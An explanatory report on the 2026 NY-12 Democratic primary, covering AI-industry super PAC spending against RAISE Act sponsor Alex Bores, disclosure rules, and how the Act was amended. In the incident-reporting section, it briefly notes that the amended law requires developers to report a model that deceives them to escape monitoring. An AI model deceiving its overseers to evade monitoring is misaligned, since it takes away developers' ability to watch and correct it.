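# The 2026 NY-12 Democratic primary: AI super PACs and the sponsor of the RAISE Act

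## The seat, the candidates and the rules on outside money

On 23 June 2026 Democrats in New York's 12th congressional district (NY-12) chose their candidate for the US House of Representatives. The district lies entirely in Manhattan and includes the Upper West Side, the Upper East Side, Midtown and Chelsea. The contest became a national story because of Alex Bores, a member of the State Assembly who had sponsored the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act), a New York State law on the safety of the most advanced AI systems. A political network with money from AI investors and executives spent millions of dollars to defeat Bores, and groups that favour AI regulation spent more to elect him. He lost to Micah Lasher, another Assembly member, by about four percentage points.

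Leading the Future, the network that opposed Bores, wants light, national rules for AI. Its donors include OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*. Brockman gave as an individual. The opposing network, Public First, supports candidates who favour AI regulation. The AI company Anthropic gave $20 million to that network's nonprofit, Public First Action, and has said that the money could not go to federal election activity.

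NOTUS reported that Leading the Future spent roughly $8 million against Bores and Public First spent roughly $13 million for him. A third group, with backing from former mayor Michael Bloomberg, spent $10 million in support of Lasher. The three groups spent about $31 million in total, while all eight candidates on the ballot had together raised about $17.7 million for their own campaigns by 3 June, the last day their pre-primary reports covered.

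### A safe seat and a closed primary

Jerry Nadler, who had sat in the House since 1992, announced on 2 September 2025 that he would not run again. He had won the 2024 general election with 80.6 percent of the vote, and no forecaster gave the Republicans a chance of winning the open seat. The winner of the Democratic primary was therefore almost certain to go to Congress and, like Nadler, might stay for decades. The Democratic nominee, Lasher, won in November with about 77 percent of the vote against the Republican Caroline Shinkle.

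New York's primaries are closed, so only voters registered with a party may vote in its primary. Republicans and independents in NY-12 therefore could not vote in the Democratic primary, which was the decisive contest, and anyone who wanted to influence the outcome with advertising had to reach registered Democrats.

The candidate with the most votes wins, however small the share. Several states hold a runoff when nobody reaches a set threshold. *Congressional pre-election reporting dates (2026)*, a calendar from the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which administers campaign finance law, lists runoffs for Texas, Georgia and Alabama, among others, but none for New York. With eight names on the ballot, Lasher won with 38.9 percent of about 108,000 votes. Under this rule, a few points can decide the race, and an outside group that wants to stop one candidate doesn't need to unite voters behind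 a particular rival, as long as any one rival finishes ahead.

### The candidates

Five candidates matter for what follows.

Alex Bores had represented part of the Upper East Side in the State Assembly since 2023. He holds a master's degree in computer science and worked at Palantir from 2014 to 2019, a job his opponents later used against him in their advertising. He entered the race in October 2025, four months after the legislature passed the RAISE Act.

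Micah Lasher had represented part of the Upper West Side in the Assembly since 2025. He was newer to elected office than Bores but had spent most of his career in New York government. He worked for Nadler, then as Bloomberg's chief lobbyist in the state capital. He later ran policy and communications at Sidewalk Labs, an urban technology company then owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, and was Governor Kathy Hochul's director of policy from 2021 to early 2024. Nadler, Hochul and Bloomberg all endorsed him.

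Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President John F. Kennedy and a political commentator with a large social media following, argued that he could bring young voters back to the Democratic Party. George Conway, a lawyer and formerly a prominent Republican activist, ran on a promise to impeach President Donald Trump and serve a single term. Nina Schwalbe, a scientist, had far less money than the other four and appeared in only one of the two televised debates, but she finished ahead of Conway.

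The leading candidates differed little on policy. Bores could not name a disagreement with Lasher when an interviewer asked. AI regulation was the issue on which outside groups saw enough difference between the candidates to spend money.

### Super PACs, nonprofits and coordination

Federal law lets an individual give a candidate only a few thousand dollars per election, and it bars corporations and unions from giving candidates money from their treasuries. The sums spent in NY-12 were possible because different rules apply to advertising that a candidate does not control.

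Those rules date from 2010. The Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* recounts that in January the Supreme Court decided *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission*, which freed corporations and unions to spend their own funds on advertisements calling for a candidate's election or defeat. In March a federal appeals court held in *SpeechNow.org v. Federal Election Commission* that the government could not limit contributions to groups that do nothing but pay for such advertising. Supporters of the resulting system regard it as a matter of free speech, while critics think it defeats the purpose of contribution limits, which is to keep large donors from buying favour.

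The legal term for the spending is "independent expenditure". The FEC's *Understanding independent expenditures* defines this as spending on a communication that expressly advocates the election or defeat of a clearly identified candidate (for example, "vote against Jones") and is not coordinated with any candidate, campaign or party. The law does not limit the amount of such spending.

An outside spender can share a candidate's goals without coordinating with the campaign. In essence, the Congressional Research Service explains, the coordination rules bar the two from communicating about certain strategic information or about timing. Whether they have done so can be complicated to determine and depends on the facts of each case. The FEC notes that a coordinated advertisement counts as an in-kind contribution to the campaign, so the ordinary contribution limits apply. If a corporation or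 union paid for the advertisement, the contribution is illegal at any size.

A super PAC is a political committee set up to make independent expenditures. It may take unlimited contributions from individuals, corporations, unions and other political committees, though the FEC's *Contributions to Super PACs and Hybrid PACs* excludes foreign nationals, federal contractors, national banks and federally chartered corporations. It may not give money to a candidate, and it must disclose its donors to the FEC in public reports.

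A politically active nonprofit operates mainly under tax law and secondarily under election law. The usual form is the 501(c)(4), named after the section of the tax code for "social welfare" organisations. Like a super PAC, it may take donations of any size and pay for independent expenditures, but the FEC does not normally treat it as a political committee, so it has no general duty to publish its donors. If it buys election advertising directly, it must report the purchase and, in some circumstances, name certain contributors. If it gives money to a super PAC, the super PAC's report names the nonprofit but may not name the people or companies who financed it. The Congressional Research Service therefore warns that the reports do not necessarily disclose the original source of the money.

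Money can pass from one super PAC to another before it is spent. This happened in NY-13, the district immediately to the north, where Representative Adriano Espaillat faced a challenge from Darializa Avila Chevalier on the same day. In May, according to City & State NY's *2026 congressional midterm elections* (2026), the United Democracy Project, the super PAC of the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC, gave $650,000 to another super PAC, BOLD America. BOLD America spent at least $2.8 million to oppose Avila Chevalier and support Espaillat. Its stated mission is to support Hispanic candidates, and its name does not suggest a link to AIPAC. The link became public in June, just before the vote, because the United Democracy Project then had to report how it had used its money in May.

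### When the donors become known

By the time of that disclosure, BOLD America had already spent most of its money, $600,000 in May and $2.2 million in June. The delay results from the FEC's reporting schedule, under which the public learns about an advertisement within a day or two but does not learn who paid for it until the committee's next full report is due.

According to the FEC's *Independent expenditures*, up to the 20th day before an election, a committee must report within 48 hours each time its independent expenditures in the race reach $10,000 or more. After that day, the threshold falls to $1,000 and the deadline to 24 hours. Spending for a candidate and spending against that candidate's opponent count towards the same total. The 48-hour rule also applies to what the FEC calls "other persons", so a nonprofit that buys advertisements itself must also follow it.

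Super PACs may file their full reports, which name donors, either monthly or quarterly. The FEC's *May Monthly Report notice for monthly filing PACs and parties (2026)* gives the monthly dates, and JD Supra's *Compliance Reminder*, a guide for committees, gives the quarterly ones. Quarterly filers that spend on a primary must normally also file a pre-primary report. The dates for the New York primary were as follows.

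| Filing | What it reveals | Period or spending covered | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48-hour report | Spending | Independent expenditures up to 3 June | Second day after the advertisement appears |
| 24-hour report | Spending | Independent expenditures from 4 June until the day before the vote | Next day |
| Pre-primary report (quarterly filers) | Donors and spending | Up to 3 June | 11 June |
| June monthly report | Donors and spending | May | 20 June |
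| **Primary** | | | **23 June** |
| July quarterly report | Donors and spending | Up to 30 June | 15 July |
| July monthly report | Donors and spending | June | 20 July |

A donor who gave to a quarterly filer on 4 June could stay out of the public record until 15 July, 22 days after the vote. A donor who gave to a monthly filer on 1 June could stay out of it until 20 July. Early voting began before the June monthly reports were due, so some New Yorkers voted before they could look up who had given to monthly filers in May.

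On 8 June Nuestro PAC, a committee that aims to mobilise Latino voters, began a large round of advertising against Lasher in NY-12. Nuestro PAC's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026), filed the next afternoon, lists $1 million for television and $750,000 for digital advertising, both through a consulting firm in Bethesda, Maryland, and $64,499.57 for direct mail through a company in Massachusetts. In the same form, the committee stated under penalty of perjury that no candidate or party was involved in the spending. Nuestro PAC (2026) reported another mailing on 11 June, which brought its total in the race to $2,007,998.

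Those filings showed how much the group had spent, which firms it had paid and which candidate it opposed, but the form has no place to list donors. A week before the primary, Hell Gate's *Morning Spew* (2026), a daily column on a New York news site, said nobody would know until after the election who had funded the advertising.

Donors can come forward before disclosure is required, but they don't have to. City & State NY reported that the American Federation of Teachers did so in NY-7, a district in Brooklyn and Queens, when it said it was helping to fund a new super PAC called Real Fight NYC. *How big money scrambled to support Espaillat in the final weeks* (Sterne, 2026) reported on 22 July, two days after the monthly deadline and four weeks after the vote, that new filings had revealed donors behind super PACs in both NY-13 and NY-7.

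Candidates faced a stricter disclosure rule than super PACs. From 4 to 20 June, under the FEC calendar, any campaign that received $1,000 or more from one source had to report it within 48 hours. A $1,000 contribution to Bores or Lasher on 10 June would have been public by 12 June, while a super PAC that received $1 million the same day could have waited until the middle of July to disclose it.

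## What the RAISE Act requires and why the industry opposed it

The RAISE Act applies to companies that train the largest AI models. They must publish a plan for preventing disasters, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state within days. Bores introduced the bill in the Assembly, where Lasher also supported it, and State Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored it in the Senate. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and it was awaiting the governor's decision when Leading the Future announced its campaign against Bores in November. By the time of the primary, that version had been replaced by a milder one that took much of its text from a California law.

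### How the text changed

In the memo he released with the bill, Bores made four initial demands of AI labs: have a safety plan, have a third party review it, not fire employees who flag risks, and disclose major security incidents (quoted in MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, 2026). He had shown drafts to the leading developers before introducing the bill, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. Some replied in detail. He said others, chiefly Californian venture capital groups, offered no real edits and later spent money to defeat the bill.

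Two of the four demands were removed before the June vote. As introduced, the bill required large developers to hire outside auditors to check compliance and report to the attorney general every year. MultiState records that an amendment removed this requirement but does not say who asked for the change. The whistleblower protections were also removed, which Bores explained by saying his office believed New York labour law already covered most of the conduct in question.

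The larger changes came from Governor Hochul. A New York governor can negotiate changes to a bill after the legislature passes it. The governor signs the original, and legislative leaders then introduce the agreed changes in a second bill, called a chapter amendment. In December 2025 Hochul proposed replacing the RAISE Act's entire text with that of California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which had become law that autumn. Lapowsky, in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, reported this from two people who had read the governor's markup, and Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) gave a similar account. She reportedly threatened a veto if the sponsors refused. Bores negotiated a compromise that kept parts of the June text, and Hochul signed on 19 December.

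Hochul's stated reason for the changes was that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to her signing memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry and says the sponsors wanted stronger rules. Both sides had courted her. Lapowsky reported that Bores had held a fundraiser that brought her campaign $250,000, and that her spokesperson said donations had no effect on her decisions. Lapowsky's sources also said her proposal went further than the city's technology lobby, Tech:NYC, had asked. Tech:NYC had preferred some of the June wording to California's.

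The amending bill repeals the entire June article and replaces it with a new one. According to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828*, the bill passed the Assembly on 11 March 2026 and Hochul signed it on 27 March.

### Which developers the Act covers

Both versions define a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The June text, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), also required the computing for the model's final training run to be worth more than $100 million at published cloud prices. The duties applied to any "large developer", meaning one that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent over $100 million in total on computing for such models.

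The June text also counted a smaller model as a frontier model if it was made from a frontier model by knowledge distillation and its own computing cost more than $5 million. In knowledge distillation, a developer uses a large model or its output to train a smaller one with similar abilities. Lapowsky reported that the $5 million clause was meant to cover companies such as DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that reportedly trained its models by distillation. But the bill's requirements applied only to large developers, so a company that distilled one model for $6 million and had trained no other frontier models would have been exempt.

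The amended text, as the New York State Senate prints it in the Assembly version of the bill, drops the cost test and the distillation clause. It covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Anyone who trains such a model is a "frontier developer". A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

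The change favours companies that spend heavily on training before they sell anything. Transformer gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, AI researcher Ilya Sutskever's company, which could have faced the full June duties with no revenue. Under the amended text, such a company must still publish a short report on each new model and disclose serious incidents. But the clause that sets fines for breaching these duties covers only large frontier developers, so a smaller developer that ignored them would face no fine under it.

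### What developers must do

The amended Act mainly requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework must describe how the developer tests for catastrophic risk, what it does about the results, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it responds to incidents. The developer must review the framework every year and explain any material change within 30 days. The Act leaves each company to set its own thresholds for how much risk is too much.

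With each new model, the company must also publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments and discloses the extent to which outside evaluators took part. That disclosure is what remains of the audit requirement, and the company doesn't have to hire an evaluator. For models it uses internally, the company must send the state a summary of any risk assessments every three months or on another agreed schedule.

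The June text went further by barring large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, that the model caused or materially enabled. The harm had to result from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it. "Deploy" included a company's own use of the model, except for training and testing.

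MultiState describes the ban as applying when the developer had found such a risk, but the text contains no such condition. The attorney general could have sued over a model that had passed all its developer's tests, and a court would have had to decide what "unreasonable" meant.

The amended text no longer bans the release of dangerous models, but large developers can face fines for breaking their own frameworks. If a company's framework says it will not release a model above a certain level of danger, releasing one anyway would violate the Act. A company that makes no such promise can release a model with poor test results, as long as it publishes an honest summary of them.

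Hochul's version also narrowed the definition of an incident. The legislature's June version required developers to report certain events, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), if they gave "demonstrable evidence" of a greater risk of critical harm. Under the amended text, a theft counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. Lapowsky wrote that the governor's draft required disclosure only after harm had occurred. As an exception, the final text requires a developer to report a model that deceives it to escape monitoring, if the episode shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and didn't occur in a test designed to provoke such deception.

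The table compares the two New York versions with California's law, for which it follows MultiState and Lapowsky.

| Provision | RAISE Act, passed June 2025 | RAISE Act, as amended | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the full duties | Over $100 million spent on training compute | Over $500 million in annual revenue | As amended RAISE Act |
| Distilled models | Included above $5 million in compute | No separate rule | No separate rule |
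| Scale of harm | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion | As amended RAISE Act |
| Ban on releasing dangerous models | Yes | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if there is imminent danger to life | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million per violation |
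| Fee to pay for the regulator | No | Yes | No |
| Takes effect | 90 days after becoming law | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2026 |

### Who enforces it

In both versions of the Act, the attorney general sues for the fines, and private citizens have no right to sue under it. A summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, gives a cap of $1 million per violation, but the bill itself allows $3 million for repeat violations. A first fine would be at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for even the smallest company that qualifies as a large frontier developer.

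Incident reports now go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services instead of to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division. The office may pass the reports on. The public cannot obtain them through freedom of information requests, though from 2028 the office must give the governor and legislative leaders an annual report with anonymised totals. Large developers must also register, name their main owners and pay a share of the office's costs. The office can fine a company $1,000 for each day it fails to register.

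Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026) reported the first appointment in September. On 17 November, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the Act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Registration is open, and large developers must complete it by 1 January.

### The case for one national rule

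Technology trade groups opposed the June text. Chamber of Progress told Hochul that it had no clear rationale or demonstrated urgency, and NetChoice also asked her to veto it. The American Innovators Network, which has backing from Andreessen Horowitz, spent at least $300,000 opposing AI regulation in New York in 2025, according to Transformer. Some of its Facebook ads described the Act as bad for startups.

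That last charge has little support in the bill's text. The June version imposed no duties on companies that had spent less than $100 million on training compute, and very few startups spend that much. Startups might still have been affected indirectly if a developer had delayed a model they planned to build on.

The argument that mattered most in the primary was about who should make the rules. Leading the Future called the Act an example of the "patchwork" of state laws that would slow American progress and help China win the race to lead in AI, and its first advertisement against Bores made the same charge. A developer usually offers one model to the whole country. If each state writes its own definitions and deadlines, the developer has to track them all, and the strictest state effectively sets the rules for the rest. On this view, Congress should set a single standard.

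This objection had some merit against the June text. By autumn 2025, developers faced the prospect of two large states with different rules on who was covered, what counted as an incident and when deadlines fell. They could probably have satisfied both states by following the stricter rule on each point, but that rule was usually New York's, and one of New York's rules could have kept a model off the market. The Act applied to any frontier model operating even partly in New York, which included nearly every model on general sale in the United States.

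The amendment removed most of these differences. Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the signing as a step towards reducing patchwork policy. Illinois has since also passed a frontier AI law, and so far states have mostly copied one another. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from a conservative think tank, finds that all three states rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The think tank calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

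They may not continue to. New York's new office can add reporting requirements by regulation, without a legislative vote, and Hochul said in September that the state could also require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch". A developer that accepts the current law can still reasonably worry about future requirements.

The claim about China has less support in either version of the act. Neither limits the size of the models American companies may train, and both apply to foreign models that operate in New York. The June version's ban might have delayed an American release, but it would also have applied to a Chinese developer of the same size. If anything, Hochul's removal of the distillation clause eased the rules for some foreign competitors.

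### The sponsors' reply

Bores and Gounardes agreed that a federal standard would be better but replied that none existed. Gounardes told Transformer that Congress "can't seem to legislate its way out of a paper bag", and Bores said that "the optimal version is one that exists". Under the amended Act, if the federal government adopts incident reporting rules at least as strict as New York's, the state office may let developers follow the federal procedure and send New York a copy. This clause covers only incident reports, so developers would still have to publish and follow a framework unless Congress overrode that duty.

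The sponsors also said the bill would require little that was new. The leading developers had made voluntary safety commitments to the White House in 2023, and Bores said he wrote the bill because companies were not living up to the spirit of those commitments. He said some were releasing models without the public safety documents they had promised. A minimum legal standard would counter the temptation to cut corners when a competitor was about to release a model.

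The text supports this for the duty to publish. A company can meet the transparency requirement with the "system card" or "model card" that many developers already issue with a new model. The legislature's findings describe safety frameworks as established practice among major developers, though they add that not every company discloses enough. The June version's ban and its requirement to record tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them had no obvious counterpart in a voluntary promise, and neither did the amended version's fees and register of owners.

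Critics on the other side can also point to the resemblance. The largest developers have had to meet nearly identical duties in California since January 2026, and one of Lapowsky's sources saw little difference between signing Hochul's draft and vetoing the bill. New York's law lets a second attorney general sue, and its final text sets a much shorter reporting deadline than California's, but these additions are modest. The version that Leading the Future attacked in November 2025 was considerably stronger than the one that will take effect.

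### Federal preemption, then and now

A federal law can override, or preempt, state law, but none had done so for AI when Leading the Future targeted Bores. BABL AI's *House Passes Controversial AI Preemption Measure in Budget Bill* describes the main attempt at preemption, a moratorium on state AI laws that the House passed in May 2025. Dozens of state attorneys general opposed it, as did the Republican senators Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley, and the Senate removed it in July.

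President Trump then issued an executive order on 11 December, eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act. It called for a "minimally burdensome" national standard and told the Justice Department to challenge conflicting state laws in court, since an executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself. ML Strategies, a lobbying and consulting firm, wrote after the signing that the department had set up a task force but had given no public sign of acting against any state. Six months later, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were increasingly passing AI laws anyway.

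On 4 June 2026, less than three weeks before the primary, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that was closer to a compromise. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, it would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". The bill would probably suspend much of the RAISE Act while putting similar duties into federal law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

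Congress has not passed it or any other law that overrides the RAISE Act. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reported that some House Democrats asked the Speaker in September to delay a recess until lawmakers had agreed on AI safeguards, but that the two parties remained deadlocked. After the November elections, Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, argued that members of the new Congress wanted strict rules but would have to get them past a president who prefers light ones. Those members take office on 3 January 2027, two days after the RAISE Act takes effect.

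## Why Leading the Future chose Bores as its first target

When Leading the Future launched in August 2025, before Bores ran for Congress, it said it would start in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio, where legislators were writing AI bills. Nadler announced his retirement days later, and in October Bores, the Assembly sponsor of the RAISE Act, entered the race for Nadler's seat. The network could now spend against him in a federal election, in one of the most closely covered districts in the country.

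### The network and its leaders

Two political consultants run Leading the Future. Josh Vlasto, a Democrat, worked for Senator Chuck Schumer and then-Governor Andrew Cuomo of New York. Zac Moffatt, a Republican, was a digital director for Mitt Romney's campaign and heads Targeted Victory, a consulting firm whose clients include the Republican National Committee. In their launch announcement, they promised to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" and also "those who support that agenda" (quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million*). They therefore planned from the start to attack individual politicians.

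Leading the Future is the name of both the network and its main super PAC, which collects the largest donations and passes money on. Two affiliated super PACs buy advertising: Think Big in Democratic races and American Mission in Republican ones. The main committee had made no independent expenditures by early June 2026, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). In 2025 it spent about $539,000 on its own running costs, mostly on consultants and lawyers. This included $89,000 for polling, paid on 28 October, three weeks before it named Bores as a target. It did not have to disclose the poll's questions.

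The main committee gave Think Big, its Democratic affiliate, $5 million in December 2025, $5 million in February 2026 and $10 million in the second quarter. A separate affiliate was useful in NY-12 because only registered Democrats could vote there, and a committee that also promoted Republicans would have been less persuasive. It also put a step between the donors and the advertisements. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a guide to the network's finances, argues that this layering obscures the original source of the money.

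The network's nonprofit arm, Build American AI, is a 501(c)(4) and does not have to name its donors. It runs "issue ads", which may praise or criticise a candidate's record on AI. According to NOTUS, if these ads avoid phrases like "vote for" or "defeat", the nonprofit only has to report its total fundraising to the tax authorities once a year.

### Who gave the money

Four people gave nearly all the money on record, although the network named a venture capital firm, an AI company and several well-known investors as backers at its launch. The table combines Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), which runs to the end of 2025, with later donations that Citation Needed compiled and with NOTUS's account of the affiliates' filings.

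| Donor | Amount | Date | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen Horowitz, on behalf of founders Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz equally | $25 million | 22 August 2025 | Leading the Future |
| Perplexity, an AI search company | $100,000 | 22 August 2025 | Leading the Future |
| Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI | $12.5 million | 12 September 2025 | Leading the Future |
| Anna Brockman, his wife | $12.5 million | 12 September 2025 | Leading the Future |
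| Ron Conway, investor | $500,000 | 21 October 2025 | Think Big |
| Lonsdale Enterprises | $250,000 | By end of 2025 | American Mission |
| Marc Andreessen | $12.5 million | 11 February 2026 | Leading the Future |
| Ben Horowitz | $12.5 million | 11 February 2026 | Leading the Future |

Andreessen and Horowitz supplied about two thirds of the total and the Brockmans about one third. Perplexity, Conway, and Lonsdale's company together gave roughly 1 percent.

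### Why the announced totals are larger

Leading the Future announced much higher sums. At launch, it said its backers had committed more than $100 million. In January 2026 it said the network had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, and by the spring its figure was over $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*. The main committee reported receipts, including bank interest, of $50.3 million by the end of December, $75.5 million by the end of March and about $75.8 million by the end of June.

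Some of the difference is probably money that donors had promised but not yet paid. The Brockmans' $25 million was half of a $50 million commitment, according to *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026). Andreessen and Horowitz made their second donation, also $25 million, in February, and the network may already have counted it in its 2025 total. The unpaid half of the Brockmans' commitment and the February donation would together explain $50 million of the roughly $74 million gap at the end of the year.

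Promises can't explain the whole discrepancy, because the figures for the network's cash on hand differ too. The network said it entered 2026 with $70 million, but Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry's $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) found $49.6 million in the super PACs' filings. If the network's figure was accurate, about $20 million was in accounts that the FEC reports do not cover, most likely those of Build American AI.

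The nonprofit's advertising also suggests it had other sources of money. In 2025, it and Leading the Future ran a $10 million campaign for federal preemption, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. But the main committee reported giving the nonprofit only $500,000 that year (NOTUS put the figure at $5 million), and the three super PACs spent less than $2 million on everything else. Unless the campaign cost far less than $10 million, most of the money for it came from undisclosed donors.

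### The Fairshake model

Vlasto is also a spokesman for Fairshake, the super PAC the cryptocurrency industry used to intervene in the 2024 elections. Andreessen Horowitz was one of its largest donors. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), Fairshake's method was to build a very large fund, use it to punish candidates who favoured regulation the industry disliked, and give money to allies or potential allies in both parties.

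Fairshake spent $10 million against Katie Porter, who lost a Senate primary in California, and also targeted Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, who lost his seat. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026) put the group's total spending at $200 million and credited the strategy with getting Congress to pass a major law on stablecoins, a type of cryptocurrency, and make progress on a broader bill that the industry wanted. The industry also had a friendly president by then, so it's hard to know how much Fairshake's spending contributed.

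Leading the Future followed the same pattern. In December 2025 it released its first two ads together, one attacking Bores and one supporting Chris Gober, a Republican running for Congress in Texas. Gober, a lawyer who had helped Elon Musk set up a political committee, had little record on AI. The network spent more than $700,000 on the Texas ad, which did not mention AI. In May 2026 it endorsed three Democrats who had all said AI needed regulation, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The network was evidently willing to support politicians who favored some AI rules, as long as those rules were federal.

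Citation Needed counted $37.3 million of spending by the network across 50 races. About $29 million supported candidates, and the other $8.2 million went against Bores, the only candidate the network spent money to oppose.

### How an attack on one candidate could influence others

Molly White, a researcher and critic of the technology industry, said in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that a single new House member has little power over AI law. She concluded that a major purpose of the super PACs on both sides was to send a message to other candidates. An observer told Fortune (2026) after the vote that such spending was partly about helping friends and hurting opponents, and partly about "sending a signal to other politicians".

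Under this reasoning, a legislator in another state weighs the benefits of sponsoring a bill like the RAISE Act, such as credit with voters or the satisfaction of passing a law she believes in, against the political risks. In the past, the main risk was hostility from lobbyists. After seeing the attack on Bores, she also has to consider how likely a super PAC is to target her and how much damage it would do. Even a small chance of an attack may deter her if it could end her career, because the benefit of sponsoring any one bill is usually modest.

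Every legislator who hears about the attack can make the same calculation, so one campaign may affect hundreds of decisions. If legislators back off, Leading the Future keeps the rest of its money and can keep threatening to spend it. The network therefore has a reason to publicise its fund before spending it, and to announce the highest total it can defend. Promised donations deter legislators as well as received ones do, because legislators cannot easily tell them apart.

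For the plan to succeed, other politicians have to understand what provoked the attack. The ads might not make this clear, because they are meant to move voters. Vlasto said that when the network entered a race it would run whatever campaign was "most effective", and its second ad against Bores was about immigration enforcement and his former employer, Palantir. In *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning*, an early 2026 account of the race, Adam Billen of Encode AI, an advocacy group that supports AI regulation, argued that the first ad showed politicians which policy would make them a target and the second showed how roughly they would be treated.

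Other legislators also have to believe they could be targeted. At $10 million a target, the main committee's receipts would pay for seven such campaigns, with almost nothing left to support allied candidates. Most state legislators would never face one, although a much smaller sum could decide a state legislative race. News of the attack reached the legislators most likely to write AI bills. Monique Priestley, a Vermont legislator, said she and Bores belonged to a group of about 20 technology-minded state legislators who kept in regular contact, and that they were "all pretty nervous".

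A threat also works better when people know how to avoid it, and here the message was mixed. Lasher had supported the RAISE Act in the Assembly too, yet the network spent nothing against him. By the summer of 2026, the network had endorsed the amended version of the Act while still opposing Bores. CNBC reported that it objected largely to his push for the stronger version. A legislator could conclude that it was fairly safe to vote for AI safety rules but risky to lead the effort to pass strict ones. That lesson would still help the industry, because a bill needs a sponsor, but it is much narrower than a warning against all regulation.

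To deter other politicians, the attack also had to hurt Bores. If he had won, they would have learned that a candidate can survive this kind of spending, as he argued before the vote. The attack could also have made him better known. On the day of the announcement, The Tech Oversight Project (2025), a group critical of large technology companies, congratulated him in a press release on becoming the first target.

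However, a defeat is weaker evidence of the network's influence than it may seem. In a field of eight, most candidates will lose whatever anyone spends, and Fortune noted that Lasher had been expected to win. Early in 2026, a person familiar with AI political spending described the opportunity as, "Defeat one of eight candidates and call it a victory." Politicians who followed the race closely could discount the result for this reason, but those who knew only that the network had attacked Bores and that he lost might not.

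Finally, a legislator who expects millions of dollars in support has less to fear from an attack. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who co-founded Public First in November 2025, called the group a "countervailing voice" that had been missing from the fight over crypto. Bores pointed to another difference, that few voters outside the industry think about crypto, whereas "everybody is thinking about AI". Polls showed that majorities favoured regulating AI, so a politician who dropped the issue to avoid an attack could lose votes.

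### The announcement and the choice of Bores

On Monday 17 November 2025, Moffatt and Vlasto named Bores as the network's first target. They accused him of pushing "ideological and politically motivated legislation" that would "handcuff" the country in AI, according to Newsio's *AI industry-backed super PAC targets New York Democrat in opening shot* (2025). They also repeated the industry's complaint about a patchwork of state laws. The network promised to "aggressively oppose policymakers and candidates" in other states, according to Politico's *Silicon Valley's anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*.

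Bores (2026), in *Silicon Valley Is Spending $10 Million Against My Campaign*, recalled that he heard the news by phone the day before, as he and his wife were getting ready to celebrate their wedding anniversary. He wrote that the network had pledged to spend "millions" against him and raised the figure to at least $10 million three weeks later. Some reports mistakenly described the campaign as "multibillion-dollar", but the whole network had announced only a little over $100 million. It eventually spent about $8 million in NY-12, less than it had pledged.

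Bores also wrote that the network's founders had said publicly that they wanted to "make an example" of him. The statements quoted above are less blunt. But the network publicly named one politician, gave his bill as the reason and promised to oppose others elsewhere, which suggests it wanted more than to keep him out of Congress. It could have bought advertisements for that purpose without announcing a campaign seven months before the vote.

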